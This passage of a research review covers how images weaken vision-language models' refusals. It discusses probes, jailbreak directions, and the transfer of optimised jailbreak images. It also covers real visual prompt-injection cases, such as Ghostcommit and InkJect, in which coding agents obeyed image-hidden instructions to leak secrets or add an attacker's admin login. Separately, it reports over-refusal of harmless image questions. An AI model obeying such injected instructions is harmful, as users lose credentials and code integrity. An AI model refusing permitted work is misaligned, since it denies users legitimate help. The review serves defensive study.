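It is weaker evidence that the photographs hid the harm, because Guo and colleagues averaged the states over all image and text tokens when the input included a picture. If the picture comes first, the causal mask makes the states at its tokens identical for both instructions. With 576 image tokens and 24 text tokens, the text contributes only 4% of the average, so even a large difference between the instructions would almost vanish. Measuring at the last token, as Zou and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

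### Recognising harm without refusing

Wei and colleagues argue that the models do recognise the harm. They tested three older models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 7,290 combinations of an image and an openly harmful written request, plus 3,000 harmless examples. The models' activations at the last token formed three distinct groups, one for harmless requests, one for harmful requests the model refused, and one for harmful requests it complied with. Probes in the middle and deep layers could tell the groups apart almost perfectly.

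If the model had represented the harmful requests it complied with as harmless, their states should have been mixed with those of the harmless requests. However, the harmless examples came from a different collection with different pictures and topics, so the probe may have separated the collections instead of detecting harm. Refused and complied-with requests must also differ somewhat at the last token, where the answer begins.

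The second piece of evidence is that answers often contained warnings even when the model complied. Wei and colleagues identified warnings by searching for a list of phrases. Some phrases, such as "illegal" and "unethical", clearly refer to harm, but others are as general as "please note that" and "it is essential to". In one of their example answers, "it is essential to" introduces advice on avoiding detection. The same answer ends with a real warning that hacking is illegal, so the list does catch warnings, but it probably overstates how often models give them. A model can also write a warning just because such answers usually end with one, and a warning at the end doesn't prove that the model had recognised the harm before it began answering.

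To measure what the image changes, Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak direction $d$ at each layer. It points from the average state of refused requests, $\mu_{\text{refused}}$, to that of complied-with requests, $\mu_{\text{complied}}$, and has length 1. The jailbreak-related shift $s$ is how far the image moves the state along this direction:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{complied}} - \mu_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{complied}} - \mu_{\text{refused}} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = \big(h(x) - h(x')\big) \cdot d$$

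Here $h(x)$ is the last token's state for the request with its image, and $h(x')$ is the state for the same request without it. Suppose each state has only two numbers. The text-only state is (2, 1), the state with the image is (6, 3), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The image moves the state by (4, 2), so the shift along the direction is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. The rest of the movement, (1.6, −1.2), is at right angles to the direction and can carry ordinary information about the image.

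To compare layers, the researchers divide the shift by the length of the whole movement, which gives 4 / 4.47 = 0.89 in this example. In real models, the result was usually above 0.3 for harmful requests the model complied with and below 0.1 for harmless ones. HADES has five generated pictures for each request, and those that matched the text more closely produced larger shifts and more jailbreaks. The wording can't explain this difference because the request was the same each time.

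The jailbreak direction affects the model's behaviour. Wei and colleagues took harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused and added a vector along this direction to the hidden states, without changing the image or the text. At the typical strength of a successful jailbreak, the model complied with 79.9% of these requests, compared with 1.6% for a random vector of the same length. Removing the shift reduced compliance.

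This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal in LLaVA-1.5, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the harm, because the model would also have complied if the vector had made the requests look harmless. Comparing two corrections helps somewhat to separate these explanations. On openly harmful HADES requests with generated pictures, removing the part of the shift that points towards "safe", as Zou and colleagues propose, cut LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate only from 77.3% to 67.2%, while removing the jailbreak-related shift cut it to 12.2%. Looking safe therefore seems to be a small part of the problem for these requests.

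Recognising harm and refusing a request can also be separate in text-only models. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal differ in some layers of two such models, most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. However, *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites several studies in which directions found by probes had no effect on the model's behaviour. This may also be true of the harm that Wei and colleagues' probes detected.

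### Openly harmful and disguised requests

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test requests. Some tests use openly harmful (explicit) requests, where the harm is already in the text and the image is an addition. Others use disguised (implicit) requests, where the text is harmless and the harm comes from the image. For example, the disguised version of a request for instructions on hacking into personal devices pairs the text "Demonstrate how to perform this activity" with a picture related to hacking.

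| Study | Where the harm is | Text-only version | Are harmful and harmless inputs separate with an image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | in the picture | caption replaces picture | poorly (about 65%) |
| Guo and colleagues | in the text | picture removed | poorly, but averaged over image tokens |
| Wei and colleagues | in the text, often in the picture too | picture removed | almost perfectly |

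Wei and colleagues object to disguised requests for two reasons. The rewritten text differs from the original, so a jailbreak may be due to the new wording instead of the image. Also, a picture can show a bomb but can hardly show fraud or a breach of privacy, so the model may never receive the harmful meaning. *MMAligner* (2026) describes one way to check for this problem, in which two other models judge whether the text-only and image versions of each request have the same intent.

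Openly harmful requests have the reverse weakness, because a probe can succeed on them by detecting the harmful words, even if the model recognises nothing in the picture. Wei and colleagues' results therefore can't refute the claim that models miss harm shown only in a picture. They also found warnings and jailbreak-related shifts with disguised requests, but the pictures they used to study the shifts also spelled out harmful keywords, which makes the harm much easier to recognise than in an ordinary photograph.

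They also attribute Guo and colleagues' result to disguised requests, which is not quite right, because Guo and colleagues paired safe photographs with openly harmful instructions. The averaging over image tokens explains that result better.

So the two accounts can both be true, for different kinds of request. A model may fail to recognise that a photograph makes an innocent-looking question harmful. When the text is openly harmful, the model may recognise the harm but fail to refuse once an image is attached. None of these studies tested this directly by running the same probe for harm on open and disguised versions of the same requests. The difference matters for defence because describing the picture in words could help the model recognise a disguised request, whereas an openly harmful request already states its harm in words.

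### Newer models and blank images

Most of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5 and related models, and newer models behave differently. On HADES requests that included both a generated picture and harmful keywords, Wei and colleagues measured attack success rates of 84.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The effect of a blank image has also mostly disappeared. Li and colleagues gave their ten models from 2025 and 2026 the same 472 harmful requests with no image and with seven kinds of image. A blank image changed the refusal rate by less than 4 percentage points in seven models. It lowered the rate by 5.5 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 7.4 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, and raised it by 10 points in Qwen3-VL-2B. A harmful image still lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%. In about half of the cases where the model switched from refusing to complying,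 it mentioned the image first.

In several commercial models, adding a blank image now makes refusal more likely. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Uncontrolled Variable* with harmless questions that sound harmful, such as questions about privacy or violence. A blank white image raised refusals from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini, and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. With neutral instructions, the refusal rate rose by at most two percentage points in three of the four models. On harmful requests, the image lowered attack success by 5 to 18 points.

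The increase in refusals varied with the colour and size of the blank image, so it isn't a sensible response to risk. Telling the three affected models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase. Longer input doesn't explain the increase, at least in Qwen3-VL-8B, which showed the same effect. That model refused 54% of requests as plain text, 47% to 54% when the text was padded to the same length as the image, and 73% to 86% with the image.

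An image therefore doesn't always push a model towards compliance. The direction and size of the effect differ even between models of similar design, which suggests that the effect depends on training. Zhang and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so it is unknown whether the images move hidden states opposite to the jailbreak direction or act in some other way.

Disguised requests remain a problem for newer models. Li and colleagues also ran their neutral-question test with images of harmful text instead of harmful pictures. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the pictures and 89.2% of the texts, while GLM-4.1V refused 10.4% and 61.7%. All ten models refused the texts more often. This is consistent with models failing to perceive harm in pictures, but the gap could also arise because a written sentence states an intention more precisely than a picture can.

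In these models, refusal depends mostly on components that respond to harmful text. Li and colleagues first used probes to find neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered. They then replaced each candidate neuron's output with its average on safe requests, and kept the neurons for which this made refusal less likely. They repeated the search for up to three rounds, disabling the neurons already found after each round to expose any backups. This gave 48 to 130 neurons per model, and disabling all of them lowered refusals of written requests by 9 to 33 percentage points.

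The same search with harmful pictures and a neutral question found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling them had no systematic effect. Disabling the text neurons reduced refusals under every image condition, so models may need to turn a harmful picture into something text-like before they refuse it. But the search would miss a visual mechanism spread thinly over many neurons. There is some sign of such a mechanism, because five directions in the hidden states were enough to capture refusals of text, while refusals of pictures needed at least 50.

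### Changing one factor at a time

Attacks often change the wording, the picture and the placement of the instruction together, so a single success rate doesn't show which change mattered. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. They combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request (such as a story or an academic analysis), five kinds of relevant picture, and two ways of presenting the instruction (as ordinary text or as text inside an image). They ran the resulting 16,320 combinations on 16 models. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack.

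The framing of the request affected attack success most. Among requests with the same aim, success rates for the most and least effective framings differed by more than 40 percentage points. Adding an image had a smaller effect.

| Image with the request | Attack success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.77% | – |
| Nature photograph | 35.49% | +0.72 points |
| Noise | 35.53% | +0.76 |
| Blank | 36.96% | +2.19 |
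| Dangerous context | 43.22% | +8.45 |
| Professional role | 43.60% | +8.83 |
| Scene of the task | 44.87% | +10.10 |
| Identity credential | 45.24% | +10.47 |
| Authorisation document | 47.73% | +12.96 |

A blank image now adds little on average, while a picture that seems to give the user permission adds much more. This effect fits none of the three explanations well. A model shown an authorisation document may identify exactly what the user wants but wrongly treat it as allowed. Better recognition of harmful content wouldn't correct that error, because the error would be about the user's authority.

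Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside Gemma-3-12B. The last token's states for authorisation documents and for dangerous scenes diverged in the deeper layers, most sharply at layer 42. When the picture was a document, the last token also paid less attention at that layer to the words that named the harm. They didn't test whether changing these states or attention weights would change the answer, so these differences may be a side effect.

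Moving the instruction from text into an image lowered the average attack success rate from 50.70% to 40.59%. Misreading explains little of this drop, because the rates were still 50.89% and 42.34% after the researchers excluded answers in which the model had misunderstood the request. In Lee and colleagues' test, the same change raised attack success on average. The size of the effect here also varied widely between models. The change altered the rate by 50.5 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, but by only 0.8 in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

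The models' overall rates ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its score may be biased, but any general leniency or strictness would have less effect on the comparisons between pictures and framings.

The delivery of a spoken request also matters. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) found that emotional delivery of the same transcript raised Qwen2-Audio's unsafe compliance from 4 to 44 of 95 requests. However, the first figure comes from one neutral attempt per request, and the second from the best of six attempts.

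### Refusing harmless questions about a picture

A safety instruction can also make a model refuse harmless questions that it would otherwise answer. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three vision-language models ordinary questions about pictures, with and without such an instruction. The instruction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate from 0% to 32% on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and from 0% to 56% on POPE, which asks whether certain objects are in a picture.

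The instruction had little to do with harm. It told the model to abstain whenever an answer was uncertain, unsupported or not explicitly visible, so some of these abstentions may have been justified. Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models still had the visual evidence and withheld it. They measured the influence of the picture at each layer $\ell$ as

$$V_\ell = z_\ell^{\text{clean}} - z_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}$$

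where $z$ is the score of the first word that the model actually produced, with the original picture and with a corrupted one. This influence persisted when the models abstained. But in those cases the first word belongs to the refusal, so the measure shows that the picture affected the refusal. It doesn't show that the model still had the correct answer.

To test that, the researchers computed the difference between the model's average hidden state when it abstained and when it answered, then subtracted that difference from its hidden states as it ran under the same instruction.

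| Model and test | Correct, before / after | Abstained, before / after | Wrong, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQAv2 | 63% / 81% | 32% / 9% | 5% / 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 53% / 63% | 28% / 5% | 19% / 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 41% / 68% | 56% / 1% | 3% / 33% |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55% / 85% | 36% / 10% | 9% / 5% |

On VQAv2, most of Qwen's recovered answers were correct, so the model had often refused questions it could answer from the image. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions, its correct answers rose by 27 points and its wrong ones by 30, so the recovered answers were no better than guesses. Wrong answers also rose more than correct ones on GQA, which tests reasoning about how objects relate. Phi-3-Vision's recovered answers on POPE were much more accurate. The claim that models refuse questions they could answer from the image therefore holds for some models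 and tests, but elsewhere the intervention may mainly have removed useful caution.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) separates the two reasons for refusing more clearly. Its safety instruction refers to harmful requests, but all the questions are harmless. If a model refuses on safety grounds, it has applied the instruction where it doesn't belong, which the paper calls policy spillover. Saying that the picture doesn't show enough is a different response, and often a correct one.

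Protective instructions can cause the same problem in models that face real attacks. When Zou and colleagues added a prompt telling the model to check the image and the request for harm, the model's hidden states moved towards "unsafe" for both harmful and harmless requests.

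## Whether an image optimised on one model affects another

Most of the evidence on how models mix pictures and text comes from open models, because researchers need a model's weights to block its connections or read its hidden states. Attackers who alter images by optimisation have the same need, since their programs must calculate how each pixel affects the output. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep these weights private. An attacker can instead optimise an image on an open stand-in and hope that it also works on the product, which researchers call transfer. If such images rarely transfer, an open model's weakness to them is poor evidence of a risk to closed products. (Plain written instructions in a picture need no optimisation, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them.)

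### Little transfer in 2024

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models. For every model they attacked, they found an image that made it give harmful and useful answers to many different requests. The same images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. They then optimised single images on groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group but failed on every model outside it.

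Optimised images transferred, with partial success, only between nearly identical models. Four models started from the same encoder, language model and projector and were trained on overlapping data. An image optimised on one of them raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. Images optimised on eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well on the target as on the attacked models. But no image worked on one close relative. Its developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model, which in effect gave the projector a different starting point. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suspected that transfer depends on how image information enters the language model.

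They also suggested a simpler explanation. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 adjustable colour values, while a typical text attack has about 20 adjustable tokens. With so many values to adjust, the optimisation can find an image that exploits peculiarities of the attacked models, which may be why breaking eight models took no longer than breaking one.

### The same function in different coordinates

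Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) developed the projector explanation into a general theory in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks on an input that all models share, such as text, from attacks on a model's internal representation. They argue that attacks on a shared input can transfer, but that attacks on internal representations transfer only if the models' representations are aligned.

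Their mathematical model has an internal state $\phi(x)$ for the input $x$ and a readout $w$ that turns the state into an output. A second model uses the same states in different coordinates, given by an invertible matrix $Q$, and adjusts its readout to match:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = f(x)$$

The two models give the same output for every input, so any change to the input changes both outputs by the same amount. If an attacker instead adds the same vector $\delta$ to each model's internal state, the first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, and these changes can be quite different.

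Suppose the state has two numbers, and model B's coordinates are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ in A becomes $(-b, a)$ in B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Readout | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Output after a change of input that moves A's state to (5, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Output after adding (2, 0) to the internal state | 5 | 3 |

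The changed input moves B's state to (−1, 5), so both outputs rise to 5. Adding (2, 0) directly to B's state gives (1, 3), and the output stays at 3 because B's readout uses only the second number. If the turn had been 180 degrees, the same addition would have lowered B's output to 1.

In larger models, an accidental match is very unlikely. If $Q$ is a random rotation and the state has $H$ numbers, the strongest internal attack on the first model keeps on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its effect when applied to the second, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction. For $H = 4096$, a common size for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that average is about 1.2%, and the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is below three in a billion.

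This argument doesn't yet explain why images fail to transfer, because a picture is also an input that all models share. If two vision-language models computed the same function of pixels and text, an altered picture would affect them equally, even if their projectors differed. Gupta and colleagues address this by treating text as the true input of a vision-language model and the picture as a disturbance of its internal states. The revised version of their paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, justifies this by noting that text enters through a shared tokenizer, while each model has its own projector for images. But each language model also has its own table for turning tokens into vectors, and different model families often split text into tokens differently. A more convincing explanation is that language models learn from enormous amounts of text and may come to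 respond to it in similar ways, while a briefly trained projector leaves more room for models to differ on unusual pictures.

### What the experiments found

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on other classifiers as on the attacked ones. Changes to hidden layers worked on the attacked classifiers but mostly failed on the others, though changes to the first layer transferred to some extent. Pixel changes can therefore transfer well, at least between models trained on the same pictures for the same task.

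For language models, the researchers optimised a set of vectors that don't have to match any words and placed them before the prompt. These internal attacks rarely worked on independently developed models, but they did transfer, often at full strength, among 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model saved during fine-tuning on three datasets. Hidden states for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between these versions and below 0.05 between independent models. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions are limited because the attacks varied a lot from run to run, even on the model they were optimised for.

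They also measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. But CKA ignores rotations, so models A and B in the example would score the maximum of 1 even though the internal attack fails to transfer between them. Cosine similarity is therefore the more relevant measure for internal attacks.

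The test on vision-language models used 16 models from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly studied. The researchers optimised pieces of text on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14, where success ranged from 0% to 100%. Success tended to be higher when the target had the same language model as the attacked pair, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference. By contrast, images optimised on eight models had failed on every model outside that group. However, the models received no picture in the text test, so it mainly shows that text attacks transfer between the language models inside them. The text also failed completely on some targets, so sharing an input is not enough for an attack to transfer.

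### Alignment after the projector

Gupta and colleagues compared vision-language models' representations of 100 small photographs and found no pair of models with similar representations just after the projector. Models with the same language model became highly similar only by its last layer. These results don't quite support the claim in the paper's abstract that internal attacks can transfer between models whose representations are sufficiently aligned after the projector.

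The researchers then left out the encoder and projector and directly optimised the vectors entering the language model. These attacks did transfer, even though the models' ordinary image vectors were dissimilar at the language model's input. The experiment therefore shows that bypassing the projector restores transfer, but it did not include a pair of models with aligned projectors. The attacks probably transferred because the language models respond to such vectors in similar ways.

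This supports the idea that the projector is the obstacle, but it has little direct relevance to attacks against products. Someone who uploads a picture can't choose the vectors that leave the projector, and there may be no picture that produces the vectors the attack needs.

### Stronger transfer in 2026

In February 2026, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reported stronger transfer of image jailbreaks and attributed earlier failures to images that overfitted the stand-in model they were optimised on. In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues reported in *One Attack to Fool Them All* that altered images misled ten leading commercial models about what a picture showed, with an average success rate of 77.1%.

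These results show that optimised images can transfer between vision-language models, which neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper had ruled out. Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they had only failed to find images that transfer. Gupta and colleagues noted that the transferable images they knew of used recognisable content, made answers more toxic in general, or aimed at one particular output. Their theory concerns a harder goal, a single image that makes a model comply with any harmful request.

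Similar encoders could explain how the September result meets the theory's condition. The stand-ins were open CLIP encoders, and many vision-language models use CLIP or a close relative. Suppose the stand-in represents an altered photograph of a dog as a street market, and a product's encoder represents it in much the same way. The product's projector was trained to pass on the meaning of ordinary pictures, so it will pass on "street market" too. The attack can then work even if the projectors differ, as long as the encoders are similar. A jailbreak image may instead have to push the language model into a state that ordinary pictures don't produce, in which case differences between projectors matter more.

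This is still a guess for the commercial models, because Nie and colleagues measured the similarity between stand-ins and targets only for open models, and the companies don't disclose enough about their encoders for anyone to check. The February result better fits the other explanation from 2024, that the optimisation had too much freedom. If so, the earlier failures were partly due to how researchers searched for images. Gupta and colleagues call the mismatch between models' internal interfaces a "natural defense" in the revised version of their paper, but developers would be unwise to rely on it while attack methods are still improving.

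Whether an attack transfers between models is also a separate question from whether a finding about mechanism does. Models A and B do the same computation, yet an internal attack on one fails on the other. Similarly, two models could both send picture information through the question's tokens and still be vulnerable to different images. If a product misreads the same altered picture as an open model, the two may have similar encoders, but we can't tell from this whether the product uses the direct or the text-mediated pathway.

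### Similar models share weaknesses

Similarity between models also seems to matter for attacks on shared inputs. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 written jailbreak prompts on 20 open language models. They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts, finding for each prompt the 100 others whose hidden states were closest to it. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbour pairs in the two models, the similarity is

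$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

If two models share 60 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity score is 60 / 140 = 0.43, because their two lists contain 140 distinct neighbours. In very similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other, but in less similar pairs how well it predicted success varied.

The researchers next made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless instructions. This raised the similarity between a Qwen model and a larger Gemma model from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that worked on the Qwen model became more effective against Gemma. The same happened with two other pairs. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden states because the training also made the models' answers more alike. The 2026 version, *Jailbreak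 Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona-based jailbreaks transfer far more often than those written in a cipher.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer an explanation that fits the rotation argument. They trained small networks to tell seven classes apart using only two internal dimensions. The seven class directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, so a change that affects one class also affects others, and an attack can exploit this interference. The most effective change to the input depends only on the lengths of these directions and the angles between them. A rotation changes neither, so the same attack works best on all models that differ only by a rotation.

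When the training data did not determine how the classes were arranged, networks with different random seeds arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data forced nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. The networks were over 95% accurate at their tasks, so two models can agree on ordinary inputs and still respond differently to altered ones. Transfer of shared-input attacks therefore depends on how similar the models' arrangements are, which CKA and the neighbour score measure. Internal attacks also need the models' coordinates to match.

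Real language models don't follow this rule consistently. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) compared CKA with the transfer of optimised text attacks. The rank correlation was +0.91 within model families but −0.34 between families, where more similar pairs tended to share fewer attacks. The researchers also trained models to move their hidden states for harmful prompts away from those of another model. Transferred attacks then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on five models, down from 36% on the most vulnerable. But the training also pushed the states towards refusal, so lower similarity can't explain the whole drop. Separating the hidden states without safeguards for ordinary text also stopped attacks, but it garbled harmless answers.

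### Should representations be more alike?

Bringing a model's image and text representations closer together can make it safer. Yang, Stice and colleagues found this when they penalised the distance between the two during pretraining. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) found that shifting one modality's vectors towards the average of the other's in CLIP-type models made outputs more stable when the vectors were disturbed, without lowering accuracy on normal inputs.

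But if language models already represent text in similar ways, tying images more closely to text could also make different models' image representations more alike. An image optimised on an open model might then transfer more easily to a closed one. The effect would depend on the method. Adding the same vector to all image representations can close the modality gap, but it doesn't change how the images are arranged relative to one another, so it wouldn't make two models' arrangements more alike. Yang and colleagues' training penalty could change the arrangement as well. Nobody has yet tested for a trade-off by measuring refusals and transfer before and after such training.

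Models may also grow more alike without anyone intending it. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as models improve, their representations converge, even across architectures and kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming. However, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a study of four models, finds that convergence depends on architecture. Gupta and colleagues warn that convergence could eventually let one internal attack work on many models.

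Their theory is also least tested on models without a separate projector, such as Chameleon. These designs may matter most, since leading proprietary models were moving towards them, according to *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024). Optimised images transferred poorly between the Chameleon models that paper studied, so removing the projector doesn't by itself make images transfer.

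Convergence might help defenders too. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) compares an encoder's representation of an input with those from several clean reference encoders and treats disagreement as a sign of tampering. This should work best against images that exploit one encoder's peculiarities. An image that transfers well could mislead the reference encoders in the same way, leaving little disagreement to detect. Training for robustness has a similar drawback. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks built on image classifiers trained to resist altered pictures transfer better to other models, because these classifiers rely on more general features that other models also use.

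## Reports from products and agents in use

Outside researchers can see only the inputs and outputs of closed products such as ChatGPT, and the outputs depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself. Most published cases are demonstrations by researchers, not attacks by criminals. They show that an attack is possible, but not how often anyone tries it or how often it would work.

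News reports tend to treat two different failures as one. In the first, a checking tool never examines the image, so an instruction written there gets past the check without any model having read it. In the second, a model reads the words correctly but treats them as a command, although they came from someone other than the user. Only the second failure can be evidence of how a model combines pictures and text.

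A single attack can also need a failure in both the model and the software. In 2023 the developer Simon Willison described a demonstration in which GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model, followed instructions in an uploaded picture and leaked the earlier conversation to an outside server. The data could leave only because the chat software contacted that server, and Willison had assumed OpenAI would block such connections.

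### An image the reviewers never opened

Ghostcommit is an attack on coding agents, AI systems that write and change software for a user, demonstrated by the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga disclosed it on 11 July 2026. In the demonstration, an attacker submits a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) that includes an image containing instructions and a text file that refers to the image. The automated reviewers let the change through because they don't examine images by default. When a developer later gives a coding agent a routine task, the agent opens the image, follows the instructions and copies the project's passwords and keys to a place where the attacker can read them.

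The researchers also tried a version with the instruction in plain text. Two AI reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, caught it immediately, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*. This comparison doesn't test how a model processes pictures, because the reviewers never looked at the image. The wording also differed, as the plain-text version contained an open request for the secrets, while the text that accompanied the image looked harmless.

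The researchers then built a reviewer that does examine images. It stopped 79 of 80 attack variants and raised no false alarms on 30 legitimate changes, according to Rankiteo's *CodeRabbit and GitHub*, a repost of a BleepingComputer article. This suggests the gap in review is fairly easy to close. However, the tool also checks the code and the text, so the result can't be attributed to the image check alone. And with only 30 legitimate changes tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%, which would annoy developers who submit changes every day.

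In many projects an attacker wouldn't need to get past a reviewer. Chattopadhyay and Ediga looked at 6,480 pull requests in 300 of the most active public projects and found that 73% of the merged ones had received no substantive review from a person or a program. This figure measures the opportunity for attack, not how many of those changes were malicious.

### The same model in different tools

In the second half of Ghostcommit, a model does read the picture. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the researchers ran Claude Sonnet in three coding tools. In Cursor and Antigravity, it read the image and wrote out the secrets. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, it read the same material but refused, explaining that leaking secrets was inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tested. In Antigravity, Claude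 Opus wrote out the secret, then recognised the attack and deleted what it had written.

Sonnet evidently could read the words in all three tools, so reading ability can't explain the different outcomes. The tools differ in their standing instructions, the files they load and what they let the model do. If Claude works like the open models described earlier, the standing instructions come before the image, so even the hidden states of the image tokens could differ between tools.

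NSFOCUS concludes that tool design matters more than the model's safety training. I'd give that conclusion less weight than the comparison seems to suggest.

In Claude Code, the model itself refused, so its safety training worked there, given the right setup. The comparison shows that the tool can affect the outcome decisively, but it does not show that safety training is unimportant.

### A security company's report

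DeepKeep, a company that sells AI security products, announced a similar weakness in July 2026 under the name InkJect. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as affected. In one test, a developer asked for a basic website information page, and the model's source material included an image with hidden instructions. The model also added a login system with administrator access for the attacker, and the developer saw no sign of this.

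This is a model failure because the model read the instruction and carried it out. DeepKeep's chief technology officer goes further, saying that models accepted instructions in an image that they would flag and refuse in text. If a matched test confirmed this, it would fit the evidence from open models that refusals learned from text carry over unevenly to images. But IT-Online reports only that success rates varied between models, and gives no figures for the text or image versions.

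Filters outside the model could also explain the result. Companies often place separate filters around a model, and one that checks only text would stop the written version and miss the picture, whatever happens inside the model. DeepKeep blames the "visual processing layer", but it tested only behaviour, not any layer of a network. The company told OpenAI and Anthropic about the problem. It concludes that businesses need purpose-built security, which it sells, so independent replication would be valuable.

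### Commands and labels in medical images

Medical studies have measured how often attacks succeed. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) ran 594 attacks on four models from 2024, using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The injected text told the model to describe the organ as healthy. The researchers put this text in the prompt, in the image or in another image shown just before it.

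| Model | Cancers missed, normal | Cancers missed, attacked | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

"Attack success" here is roughly the increase in missed cancers, so it isn't comparable with rates that count every attempt in which the model follows the instructions. Instructions in the prompt and in the image were harmful in most cases, while those in the preceding image did less damage. Telling the models to behave ethically reduced attack success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but didn't help the other three models.

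Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested newer models through their ordinary websites in April 2026. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 close-up photographs of 26 harmless moles and 26 melanomas, and added one word naming the wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 1.9%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were almost always copying the word. Their stated confidence didn't fall on average. They also gave the same wrong answer in 98% to 100% of repeated trials, so asking again would have made the error look more reliable.

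A word placed only in the image file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the pixels, did as much damage as one in the picture. An image encoder works on pixels, so this word must have reached the model another way, perhaps because the website's software passed it on as text. Güler and colleagues didn't examine that software, and they make no claim about the internal mechanism. Still, the result suggests that an attack that arrives in an image file may not work through the model's vision.

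The collapse is surprising, given that the sticky-note test had little effect on GPT-4o. One likely reason is that the models could barely judge the moles in the first place, and text has more influence when the visual evidence is weak, as Pan and colleagues found with blurred pictures. A false diagnosis printed on a medical image also acts as evidence rather than a command, because it looks like a doctor's annotation, which a model might reasonably rely on. The near-zero scores are also a worst case, because the attacker has to know the right diagnosis to supply the wrong one every time.

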